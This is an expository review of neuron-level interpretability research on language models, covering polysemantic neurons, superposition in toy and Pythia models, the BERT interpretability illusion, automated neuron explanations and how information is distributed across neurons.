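In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that responds to prefixes and suffixes, probably because a token's embedding already contains this information. They also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, but probes that used few neurons did poorly, and accuracy reached 90% only with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that even this larger probe detected unexpected words rather than false statements.

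More recent searches for less clearly defined properties have had similar difficulties. The 2026 studies of hallucination and machine-written text found long or inconsistent lists of neurons, but no single neuron as selective as those for brackets or French.

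## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

One MLP neuron in the smallest Pythia model activates on "prime factors", "International Coven", and many other phrases with nothing obvious in common. Circuits researchers explain such polysemantic neurons mainly by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Researchers reported neurons with several roles long before this explanation.

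### Earlier reports of neurons with several roles

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to work by Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity. Its earliest example from machine learning is a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature. Such a neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic, because the features may share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. A neuron that responds to both dice and poetry is polysemantic, because the two are unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is subjective, since there is no formal test for whether two things share a meaning.

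The language researchers who studied hidden-state dimensions also knew about such neurons. Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 ranking method allows for them, since one neuron can rank high for several labels. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses the terms "monosemous" and "polysemous" for neurons. It reports that in 2019 Xin and colleagues found a few neurons exclusive to one concept and others that captured several. It also mentions neurons for different senses of the same word, and Bau and colleagues' tense neuron.

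These cases are milder than the Pythia neuron. Present and past are two ends of one distinction, so it is debatable whether the tense neuron has two roles. The survey treats polysemous neurons mainly as an obstacle to reading a neuron's role from its activations, and doesn't explain why they exist. The closest it comes is its discussion of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. This encourages a network to spread information across neurons, which can explain why several of them encode the same property. Dropout alone doesn't explain why one neuron serves several properties.

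Superposition also has a precedent in language research. Gurnee and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues with first observing it, in a 2018 paper on word senses published in a computational linguistics journal. Their paper was about word vectors rather than neurons.

### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to show that a model represents more of them than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by inventing the features. The input x to their first network is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

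h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed vector h. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of learned biases. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real model, an important feature would be one that greatly improves the predictions.

Elhage and colleagues then worked out what the loss looks like when only one feature is active and has the value 1:

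Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from failing to represent features. The second is the error from interference, which occurs when an active feature i makes an absent feature j appear to be present. Interference depends on the dot product Wⱼ · Wᵢ, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, so representing more than m features requires some overlap. But ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so directions that point away from each other cause no interference as long as only one feature is active. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the error, and the network never represents more than m features.

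### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network could devote the number to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and ignore the second. Or it could store both, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂. It then recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h):

| Input | h | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
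| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

Storing both features works perfectly unless they are active at the same time, when they partly cancel out. Without the ReLU, the model would reconstruct even the first input incorrectly, as (0.8, −0.8).

The better choice depends on how often the features are active and how important the second one is. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the first feature have an importance of 1. If the network ignores the second feature, the expected loss is

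p I₂ / 3

because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. If it stores both, an error occurs only when both are active, which has a probability of p². Both recovered values are then off by the smaller of the two inputs, whose average square is 1/6, so the expected loss is

p² (1 + I₂) / 6

These are the results for four cases:

| Probability active | Importance of second feature | Loss if ignored | Loss if both stored |
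|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |

Storing a much less important feature isn't worth disturbing the first one if the features are active half the time, but it is if they are active a tenth of the time. If each feature is active with probability p, the error from ignoring one falls in proportion to p, but the error from sharing falls with p², so sharing becomes better once the features are rare enough.

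Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of varying importance with two numbers. When all the features were always active, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. The changes between arrangements were often abrupt.

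Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the paper's basic results. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), from the Redwood group, treats dimensions as a limited resource and lets a feature use a fraction of one. In its toy model, the best allocation gives each of the most important features its own dimension, makes less important ones share, and leaves out the least important. The amount of sharing depends on both the features and the network's design.

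### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The compressed vector h has no privileged basis, so any rotation of it would work equally well. To study neurons in the circuits researchers' sense, Elhage and colleagues trained another network with a ReLU on its hidden layer. It had to calculate the absolute value of each feature, which is easy to do with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A layer of 40 neurons has room for 20 features if each feature takes two neurons. The network received 100 features, with steadily decreasing importance. When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features, while the neurons for important features mostly stayed monosemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network could therefore both store features that share neurons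 and calculate with them.

Many of the neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations would come from its main feature, while its moderate activations would come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

According to the theory, networks have polysemantic neurons because using them lets a network represent more. The theory also predicts that neurons that deal with rare features should be more polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues cite two observations in support. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, and the complex things these layers detect are presumably rarer than simple edges. In transformers, neurons in the first MLP layer are extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer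 has to distinguish individually rare uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and German.

Neither observation is a strong test of the theory, because the researchers knew about both beforehand and didn't measure how rare the features in either network are. The theory can account for polysemantic neurons early or late in a network, depending on where one assumes the rare features are. Context neurons are better evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues predicted them before finding them.

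In the toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. The features on a polysemantic neuron should therefore seldom be active at the same time. "Prime factors" and "International Coven" fit this prediction, but so would most pairs of phrases picked at random.

### Compound words in Pythia

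In a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models. They chose 21 common two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security", "living room" and "prime factors". A model that processes one token at a time has to combine the words at some point. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that this happens in the early MLP layers, and that there are far more useful phrases than neurons in those layers.

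For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages ending with the phrase, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with its second word preceded by a different word. They then searched for MLP neurons that responded to the phrase but not to the other word pairs. For every phrase, they found many single neurons that distinguished the phrase from those pairs almost perfectly.

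On a much wider range of text, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. Looking only at the strongest activations would have hidden most of this variety. Without the wider test, the study might have reported a "social security" neuron, but some other inputs activated that neuron more strongly than the phrase itself.

Three neurons in the same layer all responded to "social security", but otherwise mostly to different things. When Gurnee and colleagues added up their activations, the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Invented numbers show how this can work:

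| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Phrase A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Phrase B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Phrase C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to something else than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron picks out the phrase, but a threshold of 7 on the sum of all three activations does. The next layer can apply such a threshold easily, since its neurons already add up weighted inputs. The same three neurons can also help identify phrases A, B and C, each in combination with other neurons.

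Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. It clearly shows that single neurons respond to several phrases and that a phrase can depend on several neurons. It doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, since they examined only 21 phrases in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons.

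One argument that models have more features than neurons is based on how much information they store. GPT-3 has about 5 million MLP neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. Most names take up several tokens, so the model needs a non-linear step to recognise them. This makes superposition likely, but it doesn't give a count of the features in any layer.

### Why phrases can share neurons

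Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, only A is present, and the network must not detect B as well. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must detect both without overestimating either. Alternating interference is easier to handle because the true feature usually produces a higher value than the false one, so a threshold can separate them. Simultaneous interference is harder to handle, but it is very rare when features are rare. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens are active together on only 0.01%.

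Two different phrases of the same length can't end at the same token, so the last two tokens of a text may be "social security" or "prime factors", but never both. Phrases are also either present or absent, so the network doesn't have to distinguish a weak instance of one from interference by another. Whether a text is in French is less clear-cut, and a model may have to add up many small clues to detect it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this makes such features harder to store in superposition, which may be another reason why context neurons exist.

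The pentagon shows how much difference it makes if features can't occur together. Suppose a network has to store five phrases in two dimensions, and exactly one of them is present. Five directions at intervals of 72°, each with a length of about 1.20, and a bias of about −0.45 are enough to recover it exactly:

- The phrase that is present gets 1.20² − 0.45, or about 1.
- Its two neighbours get 1.20² × cos 72° − 0.45, or about 0.
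- The other two get negative numbers, which ReLU turns into 0.

If two phrases that aren't neighbours could be present at once, both would come out as 0, while the absent phrase between them would come out as about 0.45.

Any number of mutually exclusive features can fit into two dimensions in this way, but the closer together their directions are, the larger the weights and biases must be. Ten features need weights of length about 2.3 and a bias of about −4.2. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for large input weights combined with strongly negative biases as a sign of superposition. For every neuron in all seven Pythia models, they multiplied the length of the input weights by the bias, and they found the expected pattern mainly in the early layers. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

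This evidence is indirect. The construction has one output neuron for every feature, so it describes how a network might unpack features stored in the residual stream, not how MLP neurons might share features among themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a similar mechanism could clean up interference in both cases. They also accept that something else could produce the same weights, and that other forms of superposition might not produce them.

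### Superposition or composition

A feature may need several neurons even if none of them is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with 16 items: four shapes, each in four colours. A network could have 16 neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle". It could instead use composition, with four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that two neurons together identify a red triangle. Each of the eight neurons would still have a single clear role. If the network only had to represent one item at a time, it could even use four neurons as a binary code, since four on-off values have 16 combinations. No neuron would then correspond to a shape or a colour.

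Composition is hard to distinguish from superposition with a probe, because in both cases one neuron predicts the feature poorly and several predict it well. Gurnee and colleagues describe two forms of composition, unions and intersections. A feature such as "athlete" may be a union of simpler ones, with separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. Usually only one of these neurons responds to any given athlete, so one can recognise a union by checking which neurons are active together. An intersection is harder to recognise this way. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer, and all three would be active on every example, just as the three "social security" neurons are.

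A neuron's other responses can help distinguish the two explanations. The neuron for women should also respond to female politicians and singers, and a person could describe what these cases have in common. The "social security" neurons respond to n-grams with no apparent connection, so superposition is the more likely explanation for them. However, a pattern that people don't recognise could still be a single feature in the network.

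Polysemantic neurons can also exist without superposition. A network might have as many features as neurons, but represent them along directions that don't line up with the neuron axes. This is an unlikely explanation for the compound words, because single neurons recognised the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Some neurons may be polysemantic by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random starting weights can still put several features close to the same neuron, and noise during training, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settled on one of 200 neurons at random, about 25 pairs of features would share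 a neuron.

Lecomte and colleagues proved that this can happen in simplified settings and observed it in trained models, but that doesn't establish how common it is in large language models. Making a network wider wouldn't show how common it is either. If the supply of rare but useful features is practically unlimited, a wider network might represent more of them and remain just as crowded.

Other proposed causes have less evidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes limited capacity as the main cause, but also lists redundancy from dropout and correlations in the training data that encourage features to share neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes another cause, the splitting of words into tokens. A fragment such as "vard" can belong to several words, so a neuron that responds to it may appear to have several meanings.

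*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also measured polysemanticity in GPT-2. For each class in a dataset, it selected the 30% of neurons with the highest activations, and counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. For positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was more than 60%. Two random lists of that length would share about 30%, so the overlap is larger than chance, but it is weak evidence that the shared neurons have unrelated roles. A neuron that responds strongly to any text about films would be on both lists, and so would one that has large activations on all text.

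The 2026 survey sets a much higher standard for claims about superposition. Researchers have to show that the features' directions overlap and that a specified method can recover the features from the activations. To show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, they also have to recover more features than there are neurons. A list of the different things each neuron responds to doesn't meet either requirement. By this standard, the compound-word experiment is good evidence that features share neurons, but it is still an inference that they outnumber the neurons.

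### Designing networks with fewer polysemantic neurons

If superposition results from training, a different design might prevent it. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy networks by penalizing the size of the hidden activations, but this increased the loss. They also suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, should have less superposition. Such a model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the need for features to share neurons.

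An Anthropic team that included many of the same researchers tried another approach in *Softmax Linear Units*, also from 2022. They replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the highest values. A layer of four neurons with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps almost all of its activation and becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The values (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but they shrink to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This favours features that use one neuron over features that spread across several.

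In blind tests, people found a substantially larger share of the neurons easy to interpret, and the models performed about as well as before. But the team also found signs that the new function made some features clearer by hiding others, which would then be even harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues similarly think that trying to remove superposition will probably either hide it or make the model worse, because superposition is important to how well language models perform. Sparse autoencoders instead leave the network as it is and look for the overlapping directions afterwards.

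## Testing explanations of neurons

To say that a neuron detects X is to say that it activates on every X and on nothing else. The usual evidence is a list of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, which leaves out its weaker responses.

### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that these lists can also contradict each other. They studied hidden-state dimensions, the 768 coordinates that BERT's last layer outputs for the marker at the start of each input. Researchers often use this vector to represent a whole sentence, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. The 624,712 sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

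On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Any one of these lists alone would have looked like good evidence that the neuron had a simple role.

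To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences picked at random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random ten | 29 | 14% |

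On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average seems to come from a small sample, since 25 sets would cover only about six neurons on all four collections. A random direction, which mixes 768 coordinates, produced a readable list as often as a single coordinate did, so a readable list is no evidence that a neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and sentences that are close together tend to be about similar things. The most extreme sentences in any direction are often close together, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. A few odd sentences also appear on many lists, such as a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers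 removed the most unusual 10% of Quora sentences.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency steadily rose or fell as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections. Chance would produce such a trend in about 1.7% of pairs in one collection, but almost never in all four. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find these trends because a sentence usually involves several concepts.

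The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. A larger dataset is not a substitute. For example, one polysemantic Pythia neuron responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", but when Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 would take the neuron for a detector of one German word fragment. More text contains more extreme examples, so the top 20 can become more uniform, and more misleading, as the dataset grows.

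### Precision, recall and rare features

Counting all of a neuron's activations avoids this problem, but the result depends on what the researcher counts. The paper-title neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 even though most of its activations were on other text, and invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 1,000 tokens in titles:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
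|---|---|---|
| Title | 950 | 50 |
| Anything else | 1,100 | 997,900 |

The neuron activates on 95% of title tokens, but only 46% of its activations (950 out of 2,050) are on titles, so its F1 score is 0.62. If a researcher instead tests the neuron on the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens, about one of the random tokens will activate it. Nearly all the activations in this test are on titles, and the F1 score rises to 0.97.

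Gurnee and colleagues use the neuron to predict the feature, so in this example precision is 46% and recall is 95%. Researchers who test written explanations usually use the explanation to predict the neuron, which makes precision 95% and recall 46%. The F1 score is the same either way.

Rare features are difficult to rule out even with accurate counts. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes it, one activation barely affects an average. Gurnee and colleagues therefore think it is extremely difficult to prove that their French neuron responds only to French. They recommend looking at its strongest activations in kinds of text expected to contain hardly any French, where an unrelated feature would stand out.

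### Explanations written by GPT-4

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI. They applied the same three steps to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
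2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.151. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that GPT-4 simulated the neuron badly, or that no short explanation exists because the neuron is polysemantic. Human contractors' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, so the low scores were at least partly due to GPT-4's explanations.

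In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe an experiment by Bills and colleagues that is relevant to the choice of neurons as the unit of analysis. The experiment started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between writing an explanation of each direction and adjusting the direction to fit it. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A large gain is unsurprising because the procedure optimises the score itself, but the result shows that the layer contains directions that are far easier to explain than its neurons.

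In August 2023, OpenAI disclosed that it had computed the published activations with a slightly different version of GeLU from the one GPT-2 uses. Ecosyste.ms reproduces the note. The model behaves very similarly with either version, so the difference probably matters little.

### Testing the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the explanations of 300 neurons. They drew these at random from the roughly 1,700 neurons, about 0.6% of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

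For their observational test, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the explanation. Precision was 0.64, so over a third of the examples that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron. Recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

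An explanation can get a high GPT-4 score despite such errors because Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten excerpts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the five random ones have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating examples from the explanation.

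Their test is strict in counting any activation above zero as a response. GeLU often produces small positive values, which an explanation based on the strongest activations may not be meant to cover. Counting them could lower the measured recall, but it can't explain the low precision, because with a higher threshold even fewer of the examples that fit the explanation would count as responses.

The second test was causal. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into this run should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, topics that about 27% of all the explanations mention. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons and counted how often the output changed as expected.

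The researchers chose groups of neurons in three ways: by the score of the relevant explanation, by how well the neurons' activations matched the relevant tokens, and at random. Groups chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks. On numbers, they did better than random groups but much worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the tokens accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

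No single neuron changed the output in the expected way in any task. This is weak evidence against any particular explanation, because a neuron may contribute to the answer without reversing it alone, especially if other neurons carry the same information. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because it shows that groups of the same size could have a large effect. However, selecting neurons by activation had an advantage because it used the tokens in the test itself.

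Bills and colleagues had a causal measure of their own. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

where D(simulated) is the average change in the model's predictions when GPT-4's simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulation is as good as the real neuron and 0 if it is no better than a constant. It was expensive to compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. It also answers a narrower question than the year task. An explanation could predict a neuron's activations perfectly without specifying what the neuron contributes to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

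### Formulas in place of sentences

Some errors come from the wording of the explanations. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and note that more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". They suggest that a formal language might be better.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) started with labelled concepts, as the translation group did, but allowed an explanation to combine several with AND, OR and NOT. For each neuron, they searched for the formula with the highest intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the inputs that activate the neuron and those that satisfy the formula. They began with single concepts, kept the ten best formulas at each step, and extended each by one concept.

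They applied this to an image classifier and to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The language network's neurons were 1,024 units read just after a ReLU, so they are closer to MLP neurons than to hidden-state dimensions. The concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words, and how many words the two sentences share. One neuron's formula includes the condition that "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second, and the neuron pushes the network towards "contradiction". This rule is crude, since the second sentence can omit "man" without contradicting the first.

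Unlike most explanations in words, such a formula specifies exactly which inputs should activate the neuron. It also shows how much remains unexplained. The formula for the "man" neuron has an IoU of only 0.123. In the image classifier, the average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts.

In the language network, neurons with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), while in the image classifier the relationship was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas argue that simple word rules can't solve the language task, so a neuron that follows one closely is probably relying on a shortcut. They used the formulas to write inputs that changed both networks' answers in predictable ways. This supports the formulas, but changing the input affects the whole network, so this is a less specific test than swapping one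 neuron's activation.

A formula can only use concepts that someone has labelled. One image neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it responds to vertical rails, which had no label. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the method explains only the highest activations, and they look for separate formulas for different activation ranges. Their objection applies to the image classifier, where Mu and Andreas kept only the top 0.5% of activations, but not to the language network, where they counted everything above zero. The step-by-step search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that provably finds the best formula, so a low IoU can no longer be due to a poor search.

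### Later explainers

Most later work has kept explanations in ordinary language and tried to make them more accurate. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each. They trained one model to write descriptions and another to simulate neurons, generated 25 candidate descriptions at a time, and kept the highest-scoring one.

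Neurons in this model can have large positive and large negative activations, so the two were described separately. One neuron is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast". Describing only its positive activations would miss this contrast.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the authors and could revise the descriptions to improve their scores. The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, which may have given the automatic ones an advantage. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

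These scores are much higher than the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but the models, texts and simulators all differ. More importantly, the scores were calculated from 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones for each neuron, so they have much the same limitation as those of Bills and colleagues. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions don't cover weaker activations and mention "bible" neurons that activate on text unrelated to the Bible.

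*NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron to have more than one description. One language model proposes broad explanations, another splits them into simpler parts, and a third groups these parts into separate meanings. The system then tests each description against the neuron's activations and revises it to improve precision. This suits polysemantic neurons better than a single description does, but because the meanings are drawn from strongly activating text, the list may still miss rare ones.

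Other changes concern what the explainer is shown. The website Neuronpedia still offers the OpenAI method, but since May 2025 its version has also shown the explainer which output tokens the neuron promotes most, and has told it to leave out phrases like "phrases related to". EleutherAI, a research group, gives its explainer the same kind of output information for sparse autoencoder units. This information may make an explanation more specific, but comparing activations alone can't show whether the part about the output is right. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations in vision models, covers only what activates a neuron and treats its effect on the output as a separate question.

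## How far information is concentrated, spread or duplicated

An experiment can test how many neurons are needed to predict a property, how many carry information about it, or how many are copies of each other. These are separate questions, and answering one may reveal little about the others. Suppose that each of a hundred neurons predicts whether a noun is plural with 95% accuracy. All hundred carry the information, but a classifier can do well using only one. If they are all wrong about the same nouns, they are effectively copies, and the other 99 add nothing. If each is wrong about different nouns, a majority vote would almost always be right.

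### Focused and distributed properties

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues used their classifier's weights to count how many neurons (hidden-state coordinates) of a translation encoder matter for each label. They counted neurons from the largest weight down until the weights made up 25% of the total. Months of the year took a couple of neurons. Full stops, question adverbs such as "when", and German postpositions took fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and information about place names was also spread across many neurons.

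Dalvi and colleagues conclude that information about closed classes, which rarely gain new words, is concentrated in fewer neurons than information about open ones. Part of the difference may reflect the number of words in each class. A neuron that responds to a few words can cover much of a class like month names, which has only twelve members, but very few of the thousands of nouns. The neuron count also includes copies, because the ridge part of the classifier's penalty divides the weight among neurons with similar activations.

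Some neurons served several related labels. All forms of adjectives had some neurons in common, while comparatives and superlatives also had neurons of their own. The future tense had one neuron, but several when the labels distinguished singular from plural verbs.

Retraining a classifier on a subset of neurons shows more directly how widely the information is spread. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech:

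| Neurons kept | Translation, top | Translation, bottom | Language model, top | Language model, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| 15% | 90.5% | 84.8% | 88.2% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 79.2% |

A classifier using only the lowest-ranked tenth of the translation neurons still reaches 80.6% accuracy, so the useful information isn't confined to the top-ranked neurons. But no classifier in the table beats the 91.6% baseline, which gives each word its most frequent tag, so much of the information in the lowest-ranked neurons may be about word identity rather than grammar.

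Across all label sets, the gap between the top and bottom tenths averaged 12.8 points for translation models and 25.5 points for language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more, but they caution that the architectures differ. The translation encoder reads in both directions and the language model in only one. If their layers are equally wide, the language model has half as many neurons, so 20% of its neurons is the same number as 10% of the encoder's. Comparing equal numbers of neurons is then fairer, and the results are almost the same, at 89.4% and 79.2% for the language model and 89.1% and 80.6% for the encoder.

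### How many neurons a task needs

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of neurons (hidden-state dimensions) that would let a classifier perform almost as well as it did with all of them. They trained a classifier on all layers at once and ranked the neurons by its weights. They then retrained it on the top 1%, 2% and so on, until its accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of the original.

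They studied BERT, XLNet (a transformer the same size as BERT but with a different training objective), the recurrent network ELMo, and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, and two syntactic tasks, chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases) and supertagging (giving each word a detailed label for how it combines with other words).

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
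|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Supertagging | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

ELMo and BERT need nearly the same number of neurons for part-of-speech tagging. Percentages would be misleading here, because that number is 12% of ELMo's neurons but only 4% of BERT's. In every model, syntactic tasks such as chunking need more neurons than part-of-speech tagging. The number of labels doesn't fully explain this, since chunking has about half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging.

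The size of a minimal set also depends heavily on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. Raising the tolerance from half a point to two points shrinks BERT's supertagging set from 1,500 neurons to 698. In another study from the same year, Dalvi and colleagues required only 97% of the full accuracy, and 330 neurons were enough. The two studies chose their penalties differently, but the tolerance probably explains most of the gap. The size of a minimal set is best understood as the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy, not the number that represent syntax.

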